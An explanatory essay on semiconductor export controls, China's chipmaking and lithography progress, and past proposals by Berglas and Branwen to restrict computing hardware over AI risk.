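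The DRAM limit was originally a feature size, a half-pitch of 18 nm, which proved hard to apply. A standard DRAM cell covers six times the square of the half-pitch, so at 18 nm its area is 6 × 18² = 1,944 nm², or about 0.0019 µm². In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the half-pitch with this area, and six weeks later it corrected the figure to 0.0026 µm², which corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nm. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that the roadmap's 18 nm was a theoretical model and that the chips manufacturers produced at that generation had larger cells. The third test, more than 3,000 vertical connections per die, identifies dies made for stacking into HBM.

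Finished HBM has a separate limit of 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre. Each stack on an H100 supplies 670 GB/s from about 110 mm², which is about 6 GB/s per square millimetre, roughly three times the limit.

### Total processing performance and performance density

The October 2022 rule also restricted sales of finished AI chips to China. It covered chips that were both fast at arithmetic and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 GB/s and its arithmetic unchanged. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test for links and introduced two measures:

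total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

performance density = TPP / applicable die area in mm²

The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or 15,840. It runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. Speed gained by skipping zeros does not count.

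For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the two measures combine as follows:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for sales to China from November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notify the government, which can object |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notify the government, which can object |
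| Anything else | | None |

The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 mm², which gives it a performance density of 6.04. Its TPP and density are both just above the main limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security added the density test to stop buyers from combining a larger number of smaller chips. If Nvidia cut the A100 in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, well under the limit of 4,800, but would still need a licence because its density would still be 6.04.

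A designer could try to lower the density by adding idle silicon. The formula partly prevents this, because the applicable area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors. If Nvidia packaged the half-size A100 with 413 mm² of cheap 28 nm silicon, the density would stay at 6.04. With 413 mm² of idle 16 nm silicon, it would drop to 3.0, and the chip would need only a notification. To avoid the notification too, Nvidia would have to bring the total area above 1,560 mm².

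A chip made entirely with planar transistors has no applicable area, so the formula would divide by zero. The technical note does not cover this case, but presumably only the 4,800 limit applies. The hypothetical 28 nm copy of an H100 discussed earlier would have a TPP of 800 to 2,080 per die, so it would not be restricted. A package with eight of the fastest such dies would be restricted, because their TPPs are added together.

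Neither of the two measures counts memory bandwidth. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule, using the H100's 814 mm² die with most of the arithmetic disabled. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just under the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. But its memory bandwidth is 4 TB/s, compared with 3.35 TB/s for the H100. Although it was meant to be much less capable than the H100, it could therefore generate text about 20 percent faster when serving few users at once.

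The factory limit also covers some chips that the chip limit does not. The V100, made on TSMC's 12 nm process, has a TPP of 2,000 and a density of 2.5. An American company could therefore sell it to China without a licence, but would need one to sell a Chinese factory the supplies to make it.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

Performance limits are hard to enforce when a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, must rely on the customer to say how fast a chip will be. The foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the design, and working out a chip's speed from its layout can be difficult even when analysis is allowed. In 2024 TSMC learned that dies it had made for another customer were in Huawei's AI processors.

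The earlier guidance told foundries to be suspicious of products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that chips with fewer could exceed the performance limits, and that a customer could order a die just under 50 billion and have another company package it into something larger. Its January 2025 rule reverses the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or finer, or with non-planar transistors, the law presumes that it is a restricted data-centre chip. There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

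1. An approved designer states that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the limits for restricted chips. The rule named 33 such companies, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. Other designers from Taiwan and allied countries could also do this if the foundry reported on them every quarter, but from 13 April 2026 they had to apply for approval, and their temporary status ended 180 days after they applied.
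2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and states that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. One of 24 approved packaging companies makes the same statement.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The published text gives no higher figure for 2028, presumably by oversight. A more serious slip is in one paragraph under which foundries must presume that a chip is restricted if its transistor count is *below* 30 billion, while the bureau's explanation of the rule uses the word "exceeding".

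Nobody has to count transistors one by one. The foundry multiplies the area of each die by the greatest density its process can achieve, then adds up the results for all the advanced dies in the package. With approximate densities for TSMC's processes, an estimate reaches 30 billion at these areas:

| Process | Transistors per mm² (millions) | Area for 30 billion transistors (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
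| 16 nm | 29 | 1,030 |
| 7 nm | 91 | 330 |
| 3 nm (N3E) | 216 | 139 |

A 100 mm² die on N3E has an estimated 21.6 billion transistors, so it passes. Two of these dies in one package have an estimated 43.2 billion, so the package fails. A 150 mm² die also fails, with an estimated 32.4 billion, but the estimate assumes that the densest logic covers the whole die, which it never does. The foundry may then use design software to count the transistors in the layout file. If the count is 24 billion, the chip passes.

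At 16 nm, a die would need an area of 1,030 mm² to hold 30 billion transistors, but a lithography machine can expose only 858 mm² at once. The transistor limit therefore affects only packages with several dies at that node.

The limit of 30 billion transistors may be too high for finer processes. The bureau considered it "very unlikely" that a chip below this limit would be an advanced AI chip. But the H100 gets a TPP of 15,840 from 80 billion transistors, so a chip of the same design with 30 billion would have a TPP of about 5,900, above the limit of 4,800. Such a chip would still be legally restricted, because a low transistor count removes only the presumption that it is, though a foundry that relied on the count might export it without knowing it was restricted.

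### Permitted sales to China

The government has since changed which chips it lets China buy much more than it has changed the technical measures. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence because of its memory and link speeds. In July it said it would grant those licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue from the sales. Separately, the Commerce Department announced in May that it would withdraw a January rule that would have required licences to export advanced AI chips to most of the world.

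In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the 4,800 limit, and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s. A January 2026 rule put the new policy into effect, replacing the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6.5 TB/s. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and a product's shipments to China could not exceed half its American sales. The B200 remained outside this policy because it has a TPP of 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s.

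The new rule did not relax the 16/14 nm limit on factories. Chinese companies could apply to buy chips made at 4 nm, but Chinese factories still needed a licence for American supplies to make far slower ones. The two policies are compatible if the aim is to keep China dependent on foreign chips, because the United States can stop selling chips at any time, while a factory that has the equipment it needs can keep producing.

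### Comparing node, performance and transistor count

| | Node or transistor shape | TPP and performance density | Transistor count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check it | The foundry at once; a laboratory by cutting the chip open | The designer, or anyone who can run the finished chip | The foundry for each die; the packager for the whole product |
| Redesign on the same process | No effect | Switching off arithmetic units gets a chip under the limit | A more efficient design computes more within the limit |
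| Larger dies | No effect | Lower density, same TPP | Higher count |
| Several dies in one package | No effect | TPP adds up | Counts add up |
| Many separate packages | No effect | Not added | Not added |

The Bureau of Industry and Security chose node and transistor count for the foundry rule because manufacturers can verify them without trusting the customer. A shell company can lie about a chip's purpose and speed, but the foundry knows which production line it is using. The node is also the hardest of the three measures to get around by redesigning the chip, but it is a very poor measure of computing power. Phone processors and AI chips come from the same production lines, so a rule based on the node alone has to restrict both or rely on exceptions, as the foundry rule does.

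Performance is the measure closest to what the law is meant to limit, and also the easiest to adjust. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,300. For China, Nvidia sold a version with 11 percent of the processing units disabled and a TPP of about 4,700. This version was exempt because chips not meant for data centres are exempt below 4,800, whatever their density. As with clock speed, testing a chip once is enough only if the manufacturer has made the restriction permanent.

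A fixed limit on transistor count allows more computing power as chip designs improve. The P100 of 2016 had a TPP of about 22 per billion transistors, the A100 had 92 and the H100 had 198, so a package of 30 billion transistors could do nine times as much 16-bit arithmetic in 2022 as in 2016. The government would have to keep lowering the limit to hold computing power constant, but its schedule raises the limit for products without HBM. Ordinary processors gain transistors every year, so a fixed limit would eventually restrict more of them.

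None of the three measures limits how many packages a buyer can connect. At the H100's performance density, an 82 mm² die would have a TPP just under 1,600 and fall outside every chip limit. Ten such dies in separate packages would match an H100 if the buyer could link them well enough.

The October 2022 rule has a separate test for connected machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 quadrillion 64-bit FLOP/s, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit FLOP/s, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 m³). Supplying parts for one in China requires a licence. About 1,500 H100s reach the 64-bit limit, and at a third of their peak 16-bit speed they could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in just over three weeks. But the definition does not count 16-bit arithmetic, which matters most for AI. A designer who left out 64-bit units and most of the 32-bit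 ones could build a much faster training machine that did not meet the definition.

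## SMIC's 7-nanometre chips made without extreme ultraviolet light

In September 2023 Huawei launched a line of phones with a 7 nm processor made by the Chinese foundry SMIC. SMIC printed the processor with ASML's immersion machines because no EUV machine could legally enter China. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) dates volume production on this process, which SMIC calls N+2, to 2023. TSMC had reached the same stage in 2018, Samsung in 2019 and Intel in 2021.

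SMIC had already sold some 7 nm chips in 2022. TSMC had shown that immersion machines were good enough to make them, and SMIC had hired people who knew how to use the machines. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) gives much of the credit to Liang Mong Song, who came to SMIC after working at TSMC and Samsung and brought engineers with him. He raised SMIC's 14 nm yield from 3 to 95 percent in less than a year. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) adds that Chinese factories follow a few basic principles that most Western ones will not accept. Printing all the exposures of a critical layer on one machine, as described earlier, is probably one of them.

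SMIC's next process, N+3, appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the chip in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. It comes close to the 5 nm class, which TSMC reached in 2020. SemiAnalysis, a research firm cited in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026), compared the chip's performance to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone. According to *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* (Killian, 2026), SMIC has also made chips with a smaller gate pitch than Intel's 18A, but they cost far more to make than with EUV and lack the other improvements in newer processes.

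### Several exposures for one layer

An immersion machine can print features as small as 38 nm, so the closest lines it can print are about 76 nm apart, centre to centre. The wires in TSMC's first 7 nm process are 40 nm apart and the fins 30 nm. Printing those wires in a single exposure would require a k1 of 0.14, and the fins 0.105, well below the physical minimum of 0.25. A factory therefore has to print a coarser pattern and make a finer one from it.

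One way is to split the layer between two masks, as in the earlier overlay example. The factory first covers the wafer with a hard film that will guide the etching of the layer below. It prints the first mask's lines and etches them into the film, then coats the wafer with fresh resist, prints the second mask's lines in the gaps and etches again. A third or fourth mask works the same way.

If the factory aligns both sets of lines to an earlier layer, their alignment errors combine. Two independent errors of 2.5 nm typically give √(2.5² + 2.5²), or 3.5 nm, which is 18 percent of a 20 nm gap. A layout also cannot be split between two masks if it has three features that are each too close to the other two. The designer then has to add a third mask or move the features apart, which makes the chip larger.

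The other way uses spacers, thin walls that form on the sides of a printed line:

1. Print lines 20 nm wide and 80 nm apart, centre to centre.
2. Coat everything with a film 20 nm thick.
3. Etch straight down until the film remains only on the sides of the lines.
4. Dissolve the original lines, leaving two walls for each.

The walls are 20 nm wide and 40 nm apart. If the factory treats them as the printed lines and repeats the process with a thinner film, it gets lines 20 nm apart. One round is called self-aligned double patterning, and two rounds are called self-aligned quadruple patterning. The film's thickness sets the distance between the walls, so the factory doesn't have to align a second exposure between the first set of lines.

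If the original line is 22 nm wide instead of 20, the gaps are still uneven, alternating between 22 and 18 nm. The walls also form closed loops around each line, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them into separate wires, and these cuts have to align with the pattern. Spacers produce only parallel lines of equal width, which gives designers less freedom and again tends to make chips larger.

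| Method | Closest lines (nm, centre to centre) | Exposures per layer | What mainly sets the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single immersion exposure | about 76 | 1 | The optics |
| Two split exposures | about 40 | 2 | Alignment |
| Spacers, once | about 40 | 1, plus cuts | Line width and film thickness |
| Spacers, twice | about 20 | 1, plus cuts | Line width and two film thicknesses |
| Single EUV exposure (NA 0.33) | about 26 | 1 | The optics |

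Chipmakers outside China also use multi-patterning, which Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's future looks even brighter* describes as common in factories just below the leading edge. Chinese companies are trying to take it further because they cannot buy EUV machines. TrendForce reports that SiCarrier, a toolmaker linked to Huawei, obtained a patent in late 2023 for reaching the 5 nm class with quadruple patterning. The American Enterprise Institute study discussed earlier estimates that a Chinese factory needs 1.5 to 2 times as many hours of immersion-machine time per wafer as TSMC needs with its best EUV machines. Each added exposure also needs its own coating, etching, cleaning and inspection.

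### Why large dies suffer most

Each added step is another chance for a fatal defect. The table applies the earlier yield formula, e^(−area × defect density), to a phone processor of 100 mm² and an AI die of 665 mm², about the size of those in Huawei's Ascend 910 series. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 640 of the phone processors or 80 of the AI dies.

| Fatal defects per cm² | Phone die yield | Good phone dies per wafer | AI die yield | Good AI dies per wafer |
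|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 579 | 51% | 41 |
| 0.25 | 78% | 498 | 19% | 15 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 388 | 3.6% | 3 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 235 | 0.13% | 0.1 |

A factory with half a defect per square centimetre can have a viable business making phone chips and still be almost unable to make AI chips. Huawei can use some of its defective AI dies by switching off the faulty cores.

Suppose multi-patterning requires three exposures instead of one on each of a dozen layers, and each of the 24 extra exposures adds 0.004 fatal defects per square centimetre. The defect density rises by about 0.1 per square centimetre, and the factory loses 9 percent of the phone dies and 47 percent of the AI dies that would otherwise have worked.

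The American Enterprise Institute gives a yield as low as 20 percent for SMIC's 5 nm process, and TrendForce gives one as low as 33 percent, but these figures are also hard to interpret because neither source gives a die size. If the figures refer to an AI die, SMIC has about 0.17 to 0.24 defects per square centimetre, which is not far from a healthy process. If they refer to a phone die, SMIC has about 1.1 to 1.6 defects per square centimetre, and fewer than one AI die in a thousand would be free of defects.

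Both sources estimate that SMIC's process costs up to 50 percent more than TSMC's. Epoch AI's median for a TSMC 5 nm wafer is $17,500, so a SMIC wafer that costs 45 percent more would cost about $25,400. At a yield of 20 percent, the SMIC wafer gives 16 good AI dies at nearly $1,600 each, compared with about $430 each for a TSMC wafer with 41 good dies.

An AI chip can absorb this large penalty because an H100 sells for about $30,000. *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that experts think further advances with this method are unlikely to be worth the cost. This seems right for phones, but the argument is weaker for AI chips because their buyers have few alternatives.

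### A year's output

How much AI computing power could SMIC make? Suppose it sets aside 10,000 wafers a month for Huawei's AI dies, or 120,000 a year. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two dies and performs about 780 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, so each die contributes 390 trillion. At a yield of 20 percent, the production equation gives:

120,000 wafers × 80 dies × 0.20 × 390 trillion = 7.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s

This equals about 760,000 H100s. The figure is proportional to the wafer count and the yield, neither of which outsiders know well. According to American Affairs, unlisted companies and selective leaks have made Chinese progress harder than ever to assess.

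| Yield | Good dies per year | H100-equivalents per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.96 million | 380,000 |
| 20% | 1.9 million | 760,000 |
| 50% | 4.8 million | 1.9 million |

Huawei's 2026 target of 1.6 million dies would provide as much computing power as 630,000 H100s and require 100,000 wafers at a 20 percent yield. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Huawei shipped 800,000 accelerators in 2025, most of them using dies that TSMC had made before American sanctions took effect. If most of these accelerators had two dies, meeting the 2026 target would replace the TSMC dies but add little to the total number of dies.

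The institute also estimates that China has only 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the US-led chip industry. If Huawei's target represents that share, the US-led industry makes about 32 to 63 million H100-equivalents a year. That is plausible, since the TSMC factory in the earlier example would make just over 30 million a year from 45,000 "3 nm" wafers a month. The three cases in the table amount to between 1 and 6 percent of that factory's output.

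The factory in that example starts 4.5 times as many wafers as SMIC does in this one. It also gets about nine times as much computing power from each wafer, because each wafer yields 29 good dies instead of 16 and each die is about five times as fast.

China's lithography machines would allow it to make far more. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reports that 270 of the 343 machines are ASML models able to make 7 nm chips. @lithos_graphein gives a similar total of about 350 machines. Running half the time, the 270 machines could make about 324 million wafer passes a year. At about 115 passes per wafer, that is enough for 2.8 million wafers, or nearly 18 million H100-equivalents at a 20 percent yield.

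This figure is nearly thirty times Huawei's target, but China will not get near it soon, because the same machines print memory and ordinary chips, and its factories would need matching equipment for every other step. For 2026, yield, memory and packaging are tighter limits than immersion machines, although the Center for Technology and Statecraft makes a large claim for the machines in the title of its report, *DUV Immersion Lithography: The Foundation of the US AI Advantage*. Immersion machines would become the main limit only if China solved those other problems first, or if its existing machines began to break down.

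Production may also spread beyond SMIC. *Korean Expert Predicts “Chinese ASML” by 2030* cites a Reuters report that a subsidiary of the foundry Hua Hong is developing a 7 nm process, with a target of several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

### High-bandwidth memory

An Ascend 910C carries eight stacks of HBM, four for each of its dies, so Huawei's 1.6 million dies would need 6.4 million stacks. If Huawei could get only half that many, half the dies would go unused even if they all worked.

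Since China cannot freely buy HBM abroad, a Chinese memory maker would have to learn to stack dies as well as make them. If a stack contains eight memory dies and each has a 95 percent chance of surviving bonding, only 0.95^8, or 66 percent, of the stacks will work.

About 580 dies of 110 mm² fit on a wafer. With a 70 percent yield before stacking, 6.4 million working stacks would take about 190,000 wafers a year, almost twice as many as the processors need. The yields are guesses, and the estimate leaves out the logic die at the bottom of each stack, but it shows that memory could easily use more of China's factory capacity than the processors do.

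The American Enterprise Institute names packaging as a third bottleneck. China also depends on imported chemicals. Chinese suppliers hold less than 1 percent of the market for immersion lithography photoresist, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV chipmaking tools*.

### The Chinese immersion machine of July 2026

On 27 July 2026, The Information reported that a Chinese company had begun producing its own immersion machines. ASML lost about $44 billion in market value. The reported numbers are small, although China Daily's *US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough* (2026) described the production as large-scale. The plan was for about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), while ASML installs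 about 130 immersion machines in a typical year.

The maker is Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023. It took over engineers from SMEE, China's older lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. Yuliangsheng made the Chinese machine that SMIC had been testing since September 2025, which the Financial Times compared to an ASML model from 2008.

The new machine reportedly prints 28 nm-class chips with single exposures and could reach 7 nm, and in theory 5 nm, with multi-patterning. Nobody has published its speed or overlay, and the multi-patterning claims mean little without the overlay figure. The first machines are going to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT for testing. Many critical parts still come from Japan, and late deliveries limited 2026 production to about five machines. A Japanese export ban could therefore stop the project,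 at least for a while.

Past targets for domestic lithography machines are a reason for caution. The Made in China 2025 plan called for domestic immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. In 2023 SMEE announced a 28 nm immersion machine, but no factory has put it to use. Domestic companies supplied 18 percent of the lithography equipment that Chinese factories bought in 2025, mostly for older chips and packaging. They supplied more than 40 percent of the etching and deposition equipment.

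Even if each were half as fast as ASML's and ran half the time, twenty machines could make 12 million passes a year. That would be enough for about 105,000 wafers at 7 nm, roughly Huawei's target for 2026. If their overlay is too poor for the critical layers, SMIC could use them for the other layers and free its ASML machines for the critical ones.

### The EUV prototype

China's EUV effort is much further from production. Tom's Hardware, drawing on a Reuters investigation, describes a prototype that a team in Shenzhen completed in early 2025. It produces EUV light but has not exposed a wafer. More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the programme, which Huawei coordinates. The government wants the machine to be making chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

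A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 W of EUV output, still well short of the around 600 W in ASML's production machines. With the same mirrors and resist, each exposure would take about six times as long at the lower power, because the resist needs a certain dose of light. The mirrors, vacuum system and wafer stage also have to work at production quality.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one of the company's EUV machines had reached China, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026). If the suspicion is correct, Chinese engineers could measure every part, but they would still have to make them. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers.

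The owner could also run the machine. TSMC's "5 nm" process used about 14 EUV layers. One machine exposing 175 wafers an hour for half the year could print those layers on about 55,000 wafers, more than half as many as Huawei needs for its 2026 target. But the owner would have to keep it working without ASML's engineers, spare parts or software support, so that output is very unlikely.

### When China could have its own machines

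Low and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, use ASML's history to estimate when China will begin large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips with Chinese immersion machines and of 5 nm chips with Chinese EUV machines. They don't count a prototype that makes a few chips.

The first method looks at the whole industry. It measures how long the world took from starting on a technology to using it in volume, and adds that time to the date when China started. The second looks at products. It matches China's best machine to an old ASML machine and adds the time ASML needed from there. The AI Futures Project calculations are:

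| Machine | Method | Chinese starting point | Years added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion, 7 nm | Industry | SMEE founded (2002), or its first 248 nm machine (2011) | 30 or 27 | 2032 or 2038 |
| Immersion, 7 nm | Product | 28 nm prototype (2025), like ASML's machines of 2007 | 8 to 11 | 2033 to 2036 |
| EUV, 5 nm | Industry | National plan (2015), or Huawei's larger role (2021) | 23 | 2038 or 2044 |
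| EUV, 5 nm | Product | Prototype (2025), like ASML's of 2006 to 2008 | 12 to 14 | 2037 to 2039 |

The dates for immersion lithography cluster around 2035, and those for EUV fall in the late 2030s or somewhat later. The forecasters expect readers to adjust these starting points, and there are good reasons to move them both earlier and later.

China knows which approaches worked, so it can skip xenon, for example, which ASML tried as the fuel for its EUV light source before settling on tin. It can also hire former ASML employees, copy parts from machines it owns, steal secrets and spend state money without waiting for a profit. AI may speed up software and simulation, but the forecasters find this effect especially hard to estimate.

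ASML had Zeiss for its optics and TSMC as a demanding partner, while Chinese toolmakers have had little production data to learn from. Export controls may change that, as ASML has warned.

Low and colleagues published their forecast five weeks before the July report and already expected a Yuliangsheng machine around 2027 that would resemble ASML's NXT:1950i, which they date to 2009. If the 2026 machines are as good as the NXT:1950i, the schedule moves forward by about a year. ASML took six years to go from the NXT:1950i to a machine capable of 7 nm, and TSMC reached volume production after nine. At the same pace, China would reach these stages in 2032 and 2035. Even those dates may be too early, since the first machines are only for testing.

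Other forecasts are more optimistic about China. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that by 2030 China would have entirely domestic DUV machines, as well as EUV machines not yet ready for commercial use. He may be counting an earlier stage of development than the less optimistic forecasts do.

Commercial success is also a stricter standard than necessary for a government that mainly wants AI chips. Huawei might accept a machine that broke down every week or needed twice the usual exposures, though ASML's customers would not have. Chinese machines could therefore begin to weaken export controls several years before the forecast date, especially if SMIC uses them alongside ASML's.

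### Stacking and joining chips

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will look for ways around the usual path from deep to extreme ultraviolet lithography. One is to get more performance from chips it can already make, by stacking memory on processors or connecting very large numbers of processors.

In November 2025 Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, proposed bonding 14 nm processors directly to 18 nm DRAM and said the result could rival Nvidia's 4 nm chips. The method, hybrid bonding, presses the copper contacts of two dies together without solder. The contacts can be only a few micrometres apart, which allows many thousands of short connections.

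Nvidia's V100, made at 12 nm, is a fair test of the logic. It performs 125 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s at 300 W, so matching an H100's 990 trillion would take eight V100s and about 2,400 W, compared with the H100's 700 W. Stacking the memory would save little power, because reading 0.9 TB/s at roughly 5 picojoules per bit takes only 36 W of a V100's 300 W. Even if reading memory took no power, the eight V100s would still need about 2,100 W. A newer design at the same node might halve this, to about 1.5 times the H100's power.

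Heat limits how the dies can be arranged. At the V100's density, an H100's transistors would fill nearly four large dies. If these were stacked and drew 2,100 W in total, they would produce 2.6 W of heat per square millimetre of footprint, three times as much as an H100. The dies would have to sit side by side, each with its own memory. The memory would still get hot, and DRAM loses its charge faster when hot.

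The claim is more plausible for work limited by memory. An H100 takes 18 milliseconds to read the 60-gigabyte model from the earlier example. If bonded memory supplied 10 TB/s, a 14 nm chip could read it in 6 milliseconds and generate text three times as fast for a single user. But at 0.2 gigabits per square millimetre, one layer of DRAM over an 814 mm² die holds only about 20 gigabytes, so the design would need at least three layers or several chips to hold the model. A 14 nm stack would also remain well behind the H100 in training, which depends more on arithmetic.

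Huawei has gone furthest in linking chips into a single system. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, connects 384 Ascend 910Cs with optical links and performs about 300 quadrillion 16-bit FLOP/s. Nvidia's GB200 rack performs about 180 quadrillion with 72 chips. Huawei's system is 1.7 times as fast, but it draws around 560 kW, compared with 145 kW for Nvidia's, so it uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation.

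At 7.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $550 a year for each Ascend chip, which China can easily afford. Memory is a bigger problem. Huawei's system uses 3,072 stacks of HBM, while Nvidia's uses 576. For the same amount of arithmetic, Huawei needs more than three times as many stacks, though they are an older, smaller type.

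## Berglas's proposal to return to the computers of 1990

American export rules try to slow chipmaking in one country, but some people who worry about AI want to limit hardware everywhere. The computer scientist Anthony Berglas was one of the first. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (2008, revised 2012), he argued that a program about as good at programming as people are could keep improving copies of itself, and that the result would probably destroy humanity. A small team anywhere might write such a program, but only large factories can make fast chips, so he proposed making it illegal to build faster ones.

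Berglas saw that this might come too late. Desktop computers already understood speech almost as well as people, and he estimated that speech takes up well over 0.01 percent of the brain. Ten thousand desktops should then roughly match a whole brain, and supercomputers or networks of hijacked home computers had close to that much power. He wrote that governments would therefore ideally also reduce the power of new processors and destroy existing ones. He suggested limiting computers to 10 MHz and 1 megabyte of memory, about what an ordinary desktop had in 1990.

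### What a 1990 desktop could compute

That level corresponds to a feature size of roughly 1 µm. Intel's 80286 of 1982, still common in cheap desktops in 1990, had 134,000 transistors with 1.5 µm features and ran at up to 12.5 MHz. The 80486 of 1989 had 1.2 million transistors, 1 µm features and a clock rate of 25 MHz. A limit of 1 µm would therefore allow faster processors than Berglas wanted, so he would have needed a separate limit on clock rate.

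The 80286 had no floating-point unit. With Intel's separate 80287 floating-point chip, an addition or multiplication took roughly 100 clock cycles, so a 10 MHz machine could do about 100,000 FLOP/s. Berglas called such a computer a thousand times weaker than those of his own day. That is about right for clock rate and memory, but the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 could do 15 billion FLOP/s, or 150,000 times as many, so his cap would have cut arithmetic speed much more than he realised.

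### Garages, office software and old computers

Berglas's first premise, that nobody can make powerful chips in a garage, still holds. Home-made chips have not reached even the 4004's transistor count. But the factories that made the legal chips could break the rule. A stepper using 436 nm light with a numerical aperture of 0.35 prints 1 µm features at an undemanding k1 of 0.8. With better resist and tighter control, the same machine could reach a k1 of 0.5 and print 0.62 µm features, giving 2.6 times the transistor density, so inspectors would have to check the chips as well as the machines.

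Berglas's second premise was that 10 MHz and 1 megabyte are enough for nearly all useful software, except perhaps games with elaborate graphics. People wrote letters, kept accounts and sent email on such machines, and he expected programmers to write leaner software if they had to. But pictures need a lot of memory and arithmetic however well the software is written. An uncompressed 12-megapixel photograph takes 36 megabytes. Standard-definition television has about ten million pixels per second, so a 10 MHz processor would have only about one clock cycle for each. Weather services were already using supercomputers with clock rates above 100 MHz in 1990, so a cap that applied to everyone would make forecasts worse than they were then.

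Destroying the existing computers is the least realistic part of the proposal. Berglas cited nuclear fuel as a precedent, since governments control it fairly well, and asked whether anyone would welcome cars that ran on plutonium. But governments kept plutonium out of private hands from the start, whereas billions of people already own a computer. Inspectors can also detect plutonium by its radiation, and they have no similar way to find a computer that is switched off.

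Berglas later gave up the idea. He told Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, who were surveying proposals for dealing with AI risk, that he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware. Gwern Branwen quotes their report in *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay written mostly in 2012 that makes a more careful case for regulating chip factories.

### Branwen's case for regulating factories

Branwen asked whether one or more governments could delay brain emulation, which means copying how a human brain works into software. Emulation would need enormous computing power, so slower progress in chips would delay emulation more than it would delay AI based on clever new algorithms. He argued that such a delay was feasible, but not that anyone should attempt it.

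His argument depends on the cost of factories. A leading-edge fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010, and TSMC's planned "1 nm" fab for 2028 will cost more than $32 billion. In nominal dollars, the cost has doubled about every seven years, rather than every three or four as usually given for "Moore's second law", the rule that fab costs grow exponentially. Branwen thought a fab might pass $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s, but at the slower rate it would take until about 2040.

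Companies dropped out as costs rose. The first four rows of the table come from *Slowing Moore's Law*, and the last two extend the count to the year 2026.

| Generation | Companies manufacturing it |
|---|---|
| 130 nm | 20 |
| 90 nm | 14 |
| 45 nm | 9 |
| 22/20 nm | 5 |
| 7 nm | 4 (TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SMIC) |
| 2 nm class | 3 (TSMC, Samsung, Intel) |

Branwen argued that factories are large because large ones make chips much more cheaply, so regulation that drove production into smaller, scattered factories would raise prices and slow progress, as the regulator wants. Secret factories are unlikely because a fab can draw 55 to 65 MW, needs miles of piping for purified water and takes thousands of people to build.

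Limiting feature size works well for stopping further progress but badly for going back to older chips. Freezing chips at the 2 nm generation would mean supervising three manufacturers, or just ASML if the limit were on EUV machines. A limit of 130 nm would affect at least 20 companies, and a limit of 1 µm would close or convert nearly every chip factory in the world.

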